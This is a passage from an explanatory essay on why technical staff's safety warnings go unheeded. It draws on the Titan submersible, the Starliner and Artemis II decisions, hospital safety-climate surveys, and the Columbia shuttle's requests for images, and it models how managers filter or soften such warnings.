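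Lochridge had inspected an earlier hull, not the one that imploded. OceanGate found damage in the earlier hull in 2019 and replaced it, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*. The damage lends some support to his doubts about that hull, but the defects he listed in it cannot have caused the implosion of its replacement. His broader objection, that the company was relying on a structure it had not shown to be sound, also applied to the replacement.

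The Canadian investigators describe how little OceanGate knew about its hull. Normal practice would be to put full-scale models through hundreds or possibly thousands of pressure cycles, but the company tested the second hull only four times at depths like the Titanic's. Two earlier one-third-scale models had failed at 3,000 and 3,300 meters, shallower than the wreck. OceanGate and a contractor attributed the failures to wrinkles in the carbon fiber that were worse in a small model. The company changed its manufacturing method but didn't test a small model made the new way.

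Even after the accident, nobody could put a precise figure on the risk. Investigators tested the strength of samples cut from the end of the cylinder. They calculated from the strongest sample that the hull should have survived, but from the weakest that it could have used up more than 82% of its life before the final dive. In 2018 an honest engineer could have said only that the risk was unknown, which makes it easy for an optimistic executive to assume the risk is low.

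A clearer warning came in July 2022, when people inside the Titan heard a loud bang as it rose from a dive. Four days later, a hull sensor gave abnormal readings that may have indicated damage. OceanGate did not thoroughly inspect the hull, which would have meant taking it apart. When a contractor raised the bang among other concerns, an OceanGate director replied that "you don't have an explorer mindset", and the company sent her home early.

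By then OceanGate had lost many of the people who could have interpreted such evidence. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada lists several employees with relevant expertise who left or lost their jobs after raising safety concerns or disagreeing with Rush, including a director of engineering in 2021. Nobody formally held that post during the 2023 season. The investigators thought the remaining staff probably knew too little to recognize how much the missing experts mattered.

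Rush was willing to make the dive himself, so he cannot have thought an implosion likely. His case differs from those in which executives accepted a risk that fell on passengers or people living downstream. He heard the warning and had time to consider it, but he seems not to have believed it.

### Bringing the Starliner crew home

Two astronauts flew to the International Space Station in June 2024 on the first crewed flight of Starliner, a capsule Boeing built for NASA. Five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time it could not move forward. Controllers recovered four, and the capsule docked. NASA then had to decide whether to bring the crew home in it.

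The thrusters had failed before. Engineers testing the design before its first uncrewed flight, in 2019, found that the thrusters might get hotter than they were qualified for, and three failed on the second uncrewed flight, in 2022. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's Administrator in December 2025, said that investigations of the earlier flights had often stopped before finding the cause, according to Aerospace America. In some cases officials accepted a failure as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA then agreed to fly a crew without resolving the heating problem. In a report released in February 2026, a NASA investigation team found that this had misrepresented how serious the problem was, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*.

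Decision makers knew about the thruster problem before launch and accepted it. The later argument, while the spacecraft was in orbit, was largely about whether engineers understood the thrusters well enough to trust them on the way down. In February 2026 the program's manager was still talking about engineers becoming comfortable predicting how the thrusters would perform.

The investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to engineers. Many thought the leaders of NASA's Commercial Crew Program and of Boeing had decided early to bring the astronauts back in the capsule. "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants," one interviewee recalled people saying (quoted in Roberto, 2026, *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*). Another compared opposing the favored position to "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt they had to prove the capsule unsafe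 when Boeing should have had to prove it safe, the same complaint Boisjoly had made about the Challenger launch. Interviewees also described yelling in meetings, and safety engineers being berated by people who had muted their microphones, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*.

The report gives several reasons for the leaders' attitude. NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, so that one could fly if the other was grounded. Some witnesses believed program managers thought the program could succeed only if Starliner launched. For 41 months of a five-year period, a planned launch was no more than six months away. Isaacman said more than 30 launch attempts had brought "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission*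 (2026).

Some interviewees suggested a less obvious reason, which was that several of the managers had learned their jobs in the shuttle program. Shuttle crews often had no other way home and nowhere safe to wait, so accepting the risk of reentry was frequently the only choice. The Starliner astronauts, however, were aboard a space station, and SpaceX, the other company under contract, had a capsule that could collect them.

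This time the dissenters prevailed, and in August 2024 NASA decided to send Starliner back empty. NASA's technical authorities, who are responsible for engineering and safety standards and do not answer to the program, had felt that leaders were ignoring them. Roberto quotes the investigators' finding that it took "governance intervention" to ensure further analysis before the final decision. Boeing also changed some personnel, after which discussions improved. Starliner landed in September, and the astronauts returned in SpaceX's capsule the following March.

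The landing did not settle which side was right. Starliner came down intact, so a crew aboard would probably have survived. But another thruster failed on the way down, leaving only one to control the capsule in one direction, and the investigators wrote that a crew would have died if that one had failed too.

NASA could also accept the consequences of acting on the warning. The decision embarrassed Boeing and kept two astronauts in space months longer than planned, but did not close a power station or ground an airline fleet. The argument might have ended differently if no other capsule had been available.

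### Where the warnings stopped

Boeing's chief project engineer could not consider a test result that nobody had shown him. Better communication up the organization might have fixed that. The other warnings that investigators have traced all reached someone with the power to act. Muto deferred a decision, FAA officials accepted a risk for what they expected to be a few months, and Rush rejected the warning and fired the man who gave it. In those cases, a faster or clearer report might have made no difference unless it also changed what the recipients believed or what they stood to lose by acting.

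Numerical estimates did not reliably help, either. The FAA's and Vale's were probably too low, and TEPCO's did not include a probability. The warning that prevailed, at NASA, expressed a well-founded doubt and came from people whose objections the program could not simply overrule.

| Case | Number or worry | How high it went | What the recipient did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | A tsunami of up to 15.7 meters, with no agreed probability | Deputy head of the nuclear division; the chairman heard a rough version | Asked for further study |
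| 737 MAX, before the crashes | Worries, including a "catastrophic" simulator result | Did not reach the chief project engineer | Approved the software without knowing of the result |
| 737 MAX, after the first crash | About 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's life | FAA officials | Let the fleet fly while Boeing changed the software |
| Brumadinho | 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the company's limit | Managers of dam risk; disputed beyond that | Left the canteen and offices below the dam in use |
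| Titan | A worry, with advice to keep people off the vessel | The chief executive | Fired the director who wrote the report |
| Starliner, in orbit | A worry that nobody could predict the thrusters | Program leaders, then the agency's leadership | Resisted at first, then brought the crew home on another craft |

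## Are the engineers usually right?

Most of the failures described so far killed people, which is why anyone went looking for the engineers' memos. When a launch goes well, people rarely search the files for warnings against it. In 2006, for example, NASA launched a shuttle over the objections of its chief engineer and its head of safety. The shuttle returned safely, and far fewer people remember that flight than remember Challenger. Published cases therefore overrepresent ignored warnings that came true.

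In a large organization, investigators may also find a warning easily after a disaster. If 20 engineers each objected to 5% of launches, chosen at random, 64% of launches would have at least one objection. Investigators would therefore find that someone had objected before most disasters, even though the objections were unrelated to the actual risk.

Knowing what happened also changes how people read earlier warnings. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar events, including a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them an outcome, and they judged it more probable than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. A reader who knows that the Titan imploded will probably find Lochridge's inspection report more convincing than they would have in 2018.

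Accident reports also leave out warnings that worked, which creates a bias in the other direction. If a company listens to an engineer and fixes a part, the part doesn't fail, and there is no disaster to investigate. Because the reports leave out both successful warnings and false alarms, they can't show which are more common.

### What an objection is worth

Suppose one launch in 100 fails, and someone on the technical staff objects before 80% of the failures and 10% of the successes. Out of 10,000 launches, 100 fail, 80 of them after an objection. The other 9,900 succeed, 990 of them after an objection. So 80 of the 1,070 launches that someone objected to fail, or 7.5%.

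Investigators who studied only the 100 failures would find a warning before 80 of them, and might conclude that managers ignore engineers who know better. A manager who was present for all 10,000 launches would also have heard 990 warnings that were not followed by a failure, about 12 for every one that was, and might conclude that engineers worry too much.

The manager would still be foolish to ignore the objections. Launches without an objection fail only 0.2% of the time, so launches with one are more than 30 times as likely to fail. If a delay always allowed engineers to find and fix the fault, stopping for every objection would mean about 13 delays for each failure prevented. That is clearly worthwhile if a delay lasts a few weeks and a failure kills seven people, but less clearly so if each delay closes a power station for years.

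The 92.5% success rate in this example doesn't make the engineers wrong, because someone who objects to a launch usually means that the risk is too high, not that the rocket will fail. An engineer who puts the risk at 1 in 13 can be exactly right even if 12 launches out of 13 succeed.

All of this depends on how often staff object before successful launches. The table keeps the other two assumptions and changes only that one.

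| Share of successful launches preceded by an objection | Chance of failure after an objection |
|---|---|
| 1% | 45% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 1% |

In the last row, staff object as often before successes as before failures, so an objection doesn't help predict whether a launch will fail. Accident investigators can help estimate how many failures were preceded by a warning, but they have no reason to count the objections before launches that went well. Without that count, nobody can tell which row describes a real organization.

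### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA recently launched Artemis II over public objections, and the mission ended well. In 2022 an uncrewed test flight, Artemis I, had sent the Orion capsule around the Moon. The capsule landed intact, but chunks of its heat shield had broken off during reentry. The shield is made of Avcoat, which is meant to char and wear away gradually, keeping heat from the rest of the capsule. Engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the Avcoat and cracked it.

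Apollo capsules used a similar material, but in a honeycomb of more than 360,000 small cells. Orion's shield has just under 200 large blocks, according to Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*. The public did not see photographs of the damage until May 2024, when NASA's inspector general published them in *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit*. The same audit described unexpected melting in the bolts between the crew capsule and its service module. NASA responded by modifying the design and adding protective material.

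The heat shield was harder to change because NASA had already attached one of the same kind to the Artemis II capsule, and replacing it would have delayed the mission further. NASA decided to fly the existing shield on a steeper, shorter reentry path so that it would spend less time at high temperatures. Later missions would get more porous Avcoat that let the gas escape.

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had spent two decades as a NASA research scientist, became the best-known critic of this plan. A few days before launch, he guessed that the crew had a 95% chance of returning safely, as Chang reported in *Coming home may be the most dangerous part of Moon mission*. That is a 1 in 20 risk, higher than the 1 in 30 NASA tolerates for a whole Moon landing mission. Ed Pope, a heat shield engineer, told Scientific American that the risk of the shield failing was between 1 in 5 and 1 in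 50.

Camarda's main technical complaint was about the tool NASA used to predict cracks. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (Camarda, 2026), he wrote that engineers had calibrated it on flat samples four to six inches across, whereas the real shield is curved and 16.5 feet wide. The tool estimated whether a crack would start, but not whether it would spread or break off a chunk. He also thought the new path would help little, because 40% to 45% of the medium and large chunks lost on Artemis I had come off in the first burst of heating. By his account, the Artemis II shield was even less porous than the Artemis I shield and so more likely to break up.

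Jared Isaacman, NASA's Administrator, invited Camarda to a day of technical presentations on January 8, 2026, with two reporters present. Camarda wrote that Isaacman opened the meeting by saying the decision was final, and that he never got to present his own case. Danny Olivas, a materials scientist and another former astronaut at the meeting, had served on an independent team that reviewed NASA's investigation. He also had doubts at first, but the meeting resolved the last of them, and he messaged the mission's commander to say so.

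Olivas and Camarda reached different conclusions, but Olivas told Chang that Camarda was "100 per cent correct" that NASA had no physics-based model of the cracking. Olivas thought such a model was almost impossible to build, and was reassured that NASA had made pessimistic assumptions instead. In NASA's simulations, any block that reached a certain temperature cracked and lost a whole layer, which exposed the next layer to faster heating, and so on. In every variation of the reentry that NASA tried, enough of the shield survived. A separate analysis found that if an entire block fell off, the structure underneath would still protect the crew. Camarda replied, in effect, that NASA could not know it had assumed the worst without understanding how the shield failed.

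Camarda no longer worked at NASA, and specialists took both sides, so this was not simply a dispute between engineers and managers. Paul Hill, who led the independent review, told Stahl (2026), in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*, that he had expected to tell NASA's engineers their plan would never work and "happily was surprised they had a better story". Dan Rasky, a heat shield engineer who retired from NASA in December 2025, called the decision to fly reckless. Camarda claimed that current employees were afraid to speak publicly. Olivas said he had made himself available to anyone who felt intimidated and had heard from nobody, but people would probably stay silent whether they agreed with the decision or were afraid to speak.

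The flight readiness review in March ended with a unanimous vote to proceed, KWBU (2026) reported. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, did not give a figure for the risk of losing the crew. NASA published such figures in the shuttle era, and before Artemis I it put the chance of losing the Orion capsule at 1 in 125. According to KRDO, Honeycutt said of these numbers, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean in reality."

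His caution was reasonable, because the shuttle's calculated risks had been far from the truth. But without a number, the public could not tell whether NASA's managers thought Camarda's estimate of 1 in 20 was far too high or considered a risk of about that size acceptable.

Artemis II launched on April 1, 2026, and splashed down safely on April 10. Later that month, NASA (2026) reported that Orion's heat shield had lost fewer and smaller pieces than on Artemis I, as it had expected from ground tests. In October the agency published a detailed count of 9 damaged areas, compared with 103 on Artemis I (Lausson, 2026, *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes*).

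The crew's safe return is very weak evidence about the size of the risk. If someone thought before the flight that the risk was equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, Bayes' rule implies they should still give 1 in 10 a 48% probability after one success. It would take 31 successes in a row to bring that down to 5%.

The inspection is more informative, because Camarda had said the new path would do little to prevent chunks from breaking off. The number of damaged areas fell from 103 to 9, which counts heavily against that claim and supports NASA's explanation of what had gone wrong. The result doesn't show that the crack tool was sound, since an inadequate model can still give the right answer for one flight. There won't be many more flights to test the tool on, because NASA is changing the material.

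### Surveys of ordinary hospitals

A better way to avoid counting only disasters is to study organizations that researchers chose for reasons other than a disaster. Hospitals offer the most evidence. Researchers have surveyed many of them about safety climate, which is how seriously people in an organization say it treats safety.

For *Patient Safety Climate in US Hospitals* (2008), Singer, Falwell and colleagues surveyed a random sample of staff at 92 American hospitals between March 2004 and May 2005, and 18,361 people responded. They calculated the share of each group's answers that indicated a safety problem. Frontline workers gave such answers 1.4 times as often as senior managers, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. Supervisors were in between.

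That gap is much smaller than the thousandfold one at NASA, but the two aren't really comparable. A nurse who says that colleagues fear punishment for mistakes is describing the workplace, not estimating how likely a patient is to die.

The size of the gap also varied by subject. About 34% of frontline workers said they feared blame or punishment for mistakes, compared with 19% of senior managers, according to *Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level*, a summary by AHRQ, the federal agency that helped fund the survey. But about 30% of respondents said they had encountered unsafe care, with little difference between ranks. Managers and staff seem to have agreed more about what they had seen than about what would happen to someone who admitted a mistake. A senior manager has less reason to fear punishment and may not notice that others do.

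The gap also varied greatly by profession. Frontline nurses reported far more problems than nurses in senior management, but frontline and senior physicians nearly agreed. The researchers suggested this was because most physicians keep treating patients after promotion, while other senior managers usually stop. If so, the gap comes from losing contact with the work rather than from rank itself.

| Survey | Managers' answers indicating a problem | Frontline workers' answers indicating a problem |
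|---|---|---|
| 92 US hospitals, all staff | 12.4% | 17.6% |
| 92 US hospitals, nurses | 11.5% | 19.1% |
| 92 US hospitals, physicians | 16.1% | 17.0% |
| 6 Shanghai hospitals, 2013 | 11.8% | 14.6% (physicians), 13.2% (nurses) |
| 54 Chinese hospitals, 2015 | 7.5% | 10.2% (physicians), 8.8% (nurses) |

The American and Chinese surveys used different question wording and different definitions of "manager", so comparing figures within a row is safer than comparing them between rows.

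AHRQ also reports that the hospitals with the widest gap between senior managers and frontline workers tended to have the worst safety climates overall. This could mean that out-of-touch managers make a hospital less safe. But it could be partly arithmetic, because if senior managers everywhere give similar answers, the gap will be widest wherever frontline workers give the worst ones.

None of this shows who was right, but a second study came closer to testing it. *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals* (Singer, Lin and colleagues, 2009) compared survey answers from 91 hospitals with Patient Safety Indicators, which use hospital records to flag possible harm from medical care. Where frontline workers had a better opinion of the safety climate, patients had a lower risk of the flagged events. Senior managers' opinions did not predict the risk.

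This is probably the best evidence that people close to the work know something their leaders don't, because nobody picked the hospitals for having had a disaster. But a hospital has far fewer senior managers than nurses, so chance affects the managers' average answer more, and that alone could hide a real connection. The study also compares hospitals with one another, so it can show that frontline workers complain more at more dangerous hospitals, but not that they judge their own hospital's danger accurately.

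Similar surveys elsewhere mostly find the same difference between ranks, but less consistently. *Safety Climate in Nursing Homes* (Quach, Kazis and colleagues, 2019) found that senior managers at 56 nursing homes run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs rated the home overall, and how coworkers treated one another over safety, more highly than nurses, nursing assistants and other clinicians did. The differences were a third to a half of a standard deviation, which is small to moderate. Only 26% of those invited responded, so the most dissatisfied or busiest workers may be missing.

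*Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China* (Zhou, Bundorf and colleagues, 2015) covered six hospitals in Shanghai and found that managers were more positive overall. But managers gave answers indicating problems more often than physicians or nurses did when asked whether staff could speak freely, whether their unit learned from mistakes, and whether they had seen or done something unsafe. Only 47 managers took part, so these results are uncertain. After adjustment for hospital, sex, education and experience, managers were more positive about speaking freely, and there was no clear difference on the other two subjects or on fear of shame or blame.

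A larger survey two years later covered 54 hospitals in three regions of China (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2018, *Patient safety climate in general public hospitals in China*). Managers again reported the fewest problems overall and physicians the most, but on many subjects managers' answers resembled those of frontline workers. One possible explanation the researchers give is that the managers surveyed included department directors, who still treat patients. This explanation fits the American finding about physicians.

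Sometimes the specialist is also the more optimistic one. *Patient Safety Climate* (Nelson, Stone and colleagues, 2011) found that infection prevention specialists at 149 California hospitals rated senior managers' engagement with safety slightly higher than the directors of quality did. Quality directors presumably deal with senior managers more often and so have more chances to see their shortcomings.

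### Overconfidence in both groups

Engineers can be closer to the truth than their managers and still be poorly calibrated. Separate studies have examined how well executives and engineers judge their own uncertainty.

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey, 2013) analyzes more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns, collected over ten years from finance chiefs, mostly at American companies. Each forecast included a low and a high figure, meant to contain the actual return 80% of the time. The return fell within that range only 36% of the time. Finance chiefs who gave overly narrow ranges for the market tended to do the same for their own companies' prospects, and their companies invested and borrowed more.

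The executives thought they knew more than they did. The stock market is notoriously hard to predict, and forecasting it isn't a finance chief's main job, but they could have accounted for that by giving wider ranges. Someone who makes this mistake when forecasting the market could easily make it when judging a rocket.

Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke ran a comparable exercise with engineers in the 1970s. They asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers, who specialize in soil and foundations, to predict how high builders could raise an embankment before the clay beneath it gave way. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. The embankment failed at a height outside all seven ranges.

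If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. But they were all predicting the same embankment from much the same data, so one peculiarity of the clay could have misled them all. The result is closer to one test than to seven, and is much weaker evidence than thousands of market forecasts. Still, the problem was in the engineers' own field, and none gave a wide enough range.

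Neither study tested engineers and executives on the same question, so they can't show which group is better calibrated. They also don't show whether engineers tend to overestimate or underestimate danger, because an overly narrow range can miss in either direction. An engineer who puts the risk of a launch at 1 in 100, and is sure that it lies between 1 in 50 and 1 in 200, has overestimated it if the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The shuttle's engineers probably underestimated the risk.

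## What happens to a warning on its way up?

One explanation for why technical staff and decision makers disagree about risk is that the people between them drop, soften or misunderstand what the staff believe. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a good case for testing this, because investigators had the e-mails, logs and meeting recordings and could trace one concern from person to person.

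### Three requests for pictures

About 82 seconds after Columbia launched on January 16, insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Analysts noticed the strike on film the next morning, but no camera had a clear view of it. Bob Page, who chaired the group studying the film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center, to get pictures of the wing in orbit. Hale knew how to request military images and agreed to look into it, according to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*, which reprints part of the accident board's report. That afternoon, before anyone had analyzed the strike, senior managers decided it was not a safety problem and could wait until after the holiday weekend.

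Boeing engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They were part of a Debris Assessment Team led by Rodney Rocha of NASA and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance, a shuttle contractor. By January 21 the team wanted pictures too, and the request went up by two routes. Bob White, a manager at the contractor, phoned Lambert Austin, who ran NASA's office for shuttle systems integration. Rocha e-mailed Paul Shack, the manager of a shuttle engineering office, and asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

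The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how these requests changed as people passed them on. Austin called the Defense Department but told the official that he was only gathering information. Hale called on January 22, five days after Page had asked him, and reached someone who was not the designated contact. Rocha had gone through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers saw his request as a "non-critical engineering desire".

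The military nevertheless began working out how to take the pictures. Austin then told Linda Ham what he and Hale had done. Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which had operational control of the flight. She asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for images. None did, and none knew of an official request, so NASA called off the military within 90 minutes of contacting it. Ham later said she had not known that the debris team wanted the pictures. The board thought Austin had probably mentioned White's call to Ham, but Ham never asked the debris team.

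The answer also became distorted on its way back down. Shack told Rocha that the office responsible for the orbiter was not requesting outside help. The debris team took this as a refusal of its own request, although managers were partly responding to a separate request from Page. Madera had heard that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need", a phrase that most of the team could not explain when investigators asked.

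Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)", but he printed it out and showed it to a colleague instead of sending it. He said afterward that he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command. When Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue the images through her own department, he declined because he thought managers would refuse without new data. She raised the matter anyway with a flight director, who checked with a colleague and called it "a dead issue". Rocha later told reporters that he regretted not speaking up at a managers' meeting, CBS News reported.

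### From forty minutes to three

Meanwhile, the debris team had to estimate the damage without pictures. It used a formula called Crater, which engineers had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, while the foam measured about 1,200. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, which would have exposed the aluminum underneath. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated damage in tests and did not account for the tougher bottom layer of each tile. They concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight, but stressed how uncertain it was.

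They presented this on January 24 to a room so full that people lined the hallway. An hour later Don McCormack, who managed engineering support for the mission, summarized it for Ham's team without the charts.

| Version | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Crater's result | A hole deeper than the tiles |
| The engineers' briefing, 40 minutes | No danger shown, but large uncertainties |
| McCormack's summary, about 3 minutes | No danger seen, with "a lot of uncertainty" |
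| Ham's restatement | Some tiles to replace after landing |
| Official minutes | Nothing about the strike |

The largest change in the table came when the engineers themselves turned an alarming result into a reassuring one. Ham then heard their conclusion correctly but missed most of the reasons for doubting it. The team had also considered a slide asking for images but dropped it. Three days later, a group of engineers including Rocha told a manager they agreed there was no safety issue. The board found that most structural engineers at the Johnson Space Center still wanted images but had given up trying to show that the images were mandatory.

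Columbia broke apart during its return on February 1, killing all seven crew members. The board judged that another shuttle could conceivably have rescued them if managers had established before January 22 that the damage might be catastrophic. Only Page's request came early enough to leave much chance of meeting that deadline.

### Why people soften bad news

During the flight, an engineer at another NASA center simulated a landing with two flat tires, in case heat had entered the wheel well. He sent his favorable results to a wide group but the worst ones only to his managers and a few engineers. Psychologists have studied this kind of reluctance to share bad news since 1970, when Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named it the "MUM effect", short for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages".

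In the original experiment, volunteers had a message for a man called Glen. Whether they told him what it said depended on how pleasant they expected him to find the news, according to a summary by Vaswani (2014). Once Glen prompted them, all but one told him. If the same holds for managers, many could learn more by asking, which Ham did not do with the debris team.

Later experiments found the same reluctance in other settings. In Dibble's *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (2008), people who had to tell another participant a made-up test score waited longer when the score was lower. The thesis also describes a study of an agency for disabled people, where workers took longer to notify applicants when the agency refused them aid than when it granted it.

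Researchers disagree about why people hesitate to share bad news. Most early studies suggested that people fear looking bad. But Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine knowing a close friend's exam result. Their reluctance to share it averaged 5.4 out of 7 if the friend had failed and 2.3 if the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of blame did. Employees may care less about a vice president's feelings than about a close friend's, but if some of their reluctance comes from kindness, a rule against retaliation won't remove all of it.

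Fear of blame is reasonable too. *Physicians’ Lived Experience of Breaking Bad News in Clinical Practice* cites several studies in which people blamed the messenger, even for things the messenger could not control.

These experiments mostly measured hesitation over personal news, and people don't always play down a danger. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, participants read articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical, and then wrote to someone about it. Negative statements made up 36% of the articles but 43% of the messages from participants whom the researchers had not put under stress. Unlike an engineer reporting a fault in a manager's program, these participants had no stake in the subject, and the danger did not reflect badly on the person they were writing to.

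### When speaking up seems useless or dangerous

Other people say nothing. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argue that withholding information about problems is often a shared habit rather than one person's timidity. In *Sounds of Silence*, they attribute this silence to two beliefs, that speaking up will be punished and that it won't change anything. They also cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly.

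For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in various industries. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* reports that 85% of them had kept quiet about a concern. The third most common reason for staying silent was the belief that speaking up would make no difference, according to NYU Stern (2015).

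Almost everyone has let some complaint drop, and the 85% figure doesn't show how many of the concerns were serious or correct. But both beliefs were present at NASA. Members of the debris team told the board that people who raised contrary views about safety risked ridicule from peers and managers, and Rocha turned down Conte's offer because he expected it to fail. Employees who expect to be ignored will keep quiet even if their company never punishes anyone.

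### Agreeing with the boss

An employee who feels no fear or embarrassment may still distort a report because the pay system rewards it. The economist Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) shows how this happens with a mathematical model. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* outlines the model's basic structure.

Suppose a manager wants to know the lowest temperature at which a seal works. An engineer can find out more by running tests, but the manager can't see how hard the engineer has worked. The manager has a rough estimate, and nobody will ever learn the true answer. The manager can therefore reward careful work only by paying the engineer more when the report is close to that estimate. This makes some sense, since both are estimates of the same temperature and a careless report will usually be further from the manager's.

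Suppose an engineer's tests point to 55°F, and the engineer is paid more the closer the report is to the manager's own estimate. If the engineer has no idea what the manager thinks, 55 is also the best guess of the manager's estimate, so the honest report pays best. If the engineer overhears the manager mention 40, and considers that remark and the tests equally good guides to the manager's estimate, the report that pays best is halfway between, at 47.5. If the engineer knows the manager's estimate is 40, the report that pays best is 40. The manager then learns nothing from the report, and the engineer has no reason to run the tests.

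The manager can't easily correct for this without knowing what the engineer overheard. Prendergast showed that a firm may do better without this kind of incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for more honesty. A manager could also keep quiet until the staff have reported, but Columbia's managers made their low level of concern known on the second day of the flight.

The model describes an incentive and doesn't measure how many people act on it. But it applies especially well to rare catastrophes, because the truth may take decades to emerge. An engineer who wrongly agrees with the boss that a risk is 1 in 100,000 may retire before anyone discovers the mistake, whereas a weather forecaster's mistake is public the next day.

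People can also slant advice when they and their boss want nearly the same thing. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a decision maker who might reject them all. The adviser sometimes recommends the project that looks better to the decision maker, even if another would be better for both. Similarly, an engineer might propose a modest repair, which a manager will accept, instead of the redesign the evidence supports.

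### What a summary leaves out

Warnings also lose information when honest people shorten them. For the board, Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, examined one of the debris team's slides. Its title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which a busy reader could take to mean that the tiles were probably safe. The last line gave an early estimate of the foam's volume, 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. Tufte suggested replacing "Conservatism" in the title with "Irrelevance of Two Models".

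Leaving out uncertainty can also make a risk look smaller. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a risk is 1 in 1,000 but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10. The overall probability of disaster is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1 in 92. If a summary gives only the most likely value, 1 in 1,000, the manager will underestimate the risk by a factor of about 11.

Converting numbers into colors loses more information. If a chart shows every risk below 1 in 50 as green, risks of 1 in 60 and 1 in 10,000 look the same.

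A readiness vote reduces each department's risk estimate to yes or no. Suppose ten departments each estimate a 2% chance that their own part will destroy the vehicle, and each votes to launch if its estimate is below 5%. The vote is unanimous, but if the failures are independent, the chance of losing the vehicle is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Although every department answered honestly, an executive who sees ten yes votes could easily conclude that the risk is tiny. Someone has to combine the estimates before the vote, because the votes don't include them.

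### Four managers in a row

Small losses at each level of management add up. If each of four managers has a 70% chance of passing a warning on, it has a 24% chance (0.7^4) of reaching the top. For half of all warnings to reach the top, each manager would have to pass on 84% of the warnings they receive.

This assumes that the managers decide independently. If they all have the same idea of what is serious, a warning that gets past one will probably get past the others. In the extreme case where they always agree, 70% of warnings get through.

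Additional routes for a warning help if they are independent. If each of three independent routes has a 24% chance of success, the warning gets through 56% of the time. Columbia's engineers and analysts made three requests, but all of them depended on the same small group of program managers.

When several managers soften a warning, their reductions multiply. If each of four managers halves the stated risk, 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 1,600. To get from 1 in 100 to the 1 in 100,000 that NASA managers quoted before the Challenger accident, each would have to divide the risk by about 5.6. That is a very large reduction for each manager to make, and officials seem to have got their figure elsewhere, so softening probably explains only a small part of the gap.

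### Why organizations filter anyway

Executives can't read every concern. Before Ham's team first discussed the foam on January 21, it dealt with a leaking water separator, a jammed camera and a shuttle that was 150 pounds too heavy for landing. After the cancellation, a NASA liaison officer asked the military to accept future requests only through official channels, to avoid alarming people about problems "that have not been fully vetted".

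Managers have good reason to filter concerns before they reach an executive. Suppose staff raise 1,000 concerns a year, of which 10 are serious, and an executive has time to examine about 60. Choosing 60 at random would catch fewer than one serious concern on average. A manager who passes on 80% of the serious concerns and 5% of the others would send up about 58, including 8 serious ones. The table shows the effect of adding more managers of equal skill, each independently filtering the concerns the previous one passed on.

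| Managers who have filtered the concerns | Serious concerns left | Other concerns left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 |
| 1 | 8 | 50 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.1 | Almost none |

The first manager to filter concerns makes the executive's job possible by removing noise. After the second manager, little noise is left, and further filtering mostly discards serious warnings. To filter well, managers also have to judge the content of a concern. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticized NASA managers for asking who wanted photographs of the shuttle in orbit instead of whether the photographs would be useful.

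### Filtering or judgment?

An investigator who blames filtering for a gap between staff and executives has to show that the decision maker never heard something the staff believed, and that hearing it would have changed the decision maker's mind. The Fukushima executive who asked for further study does not meet the first condition, because he had received the 15.7-meter tsunami figure.

A company could check whether warnings are reaching its executives before a disaster by asking them what they think the technical staff's estimate of the risk is. If the staff believe the risk is 1 in 50, an executive who guesses that they believe 1 in 1,000 has not heard them, while one who guesses correctly but still believes 1 in 1,000 disagrees with them. A stronger test would randomly give executives either the usual summary or the staff's own estimates and reasons. If both groups ended up with the same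 view, filtering would not be causing the disagreement.

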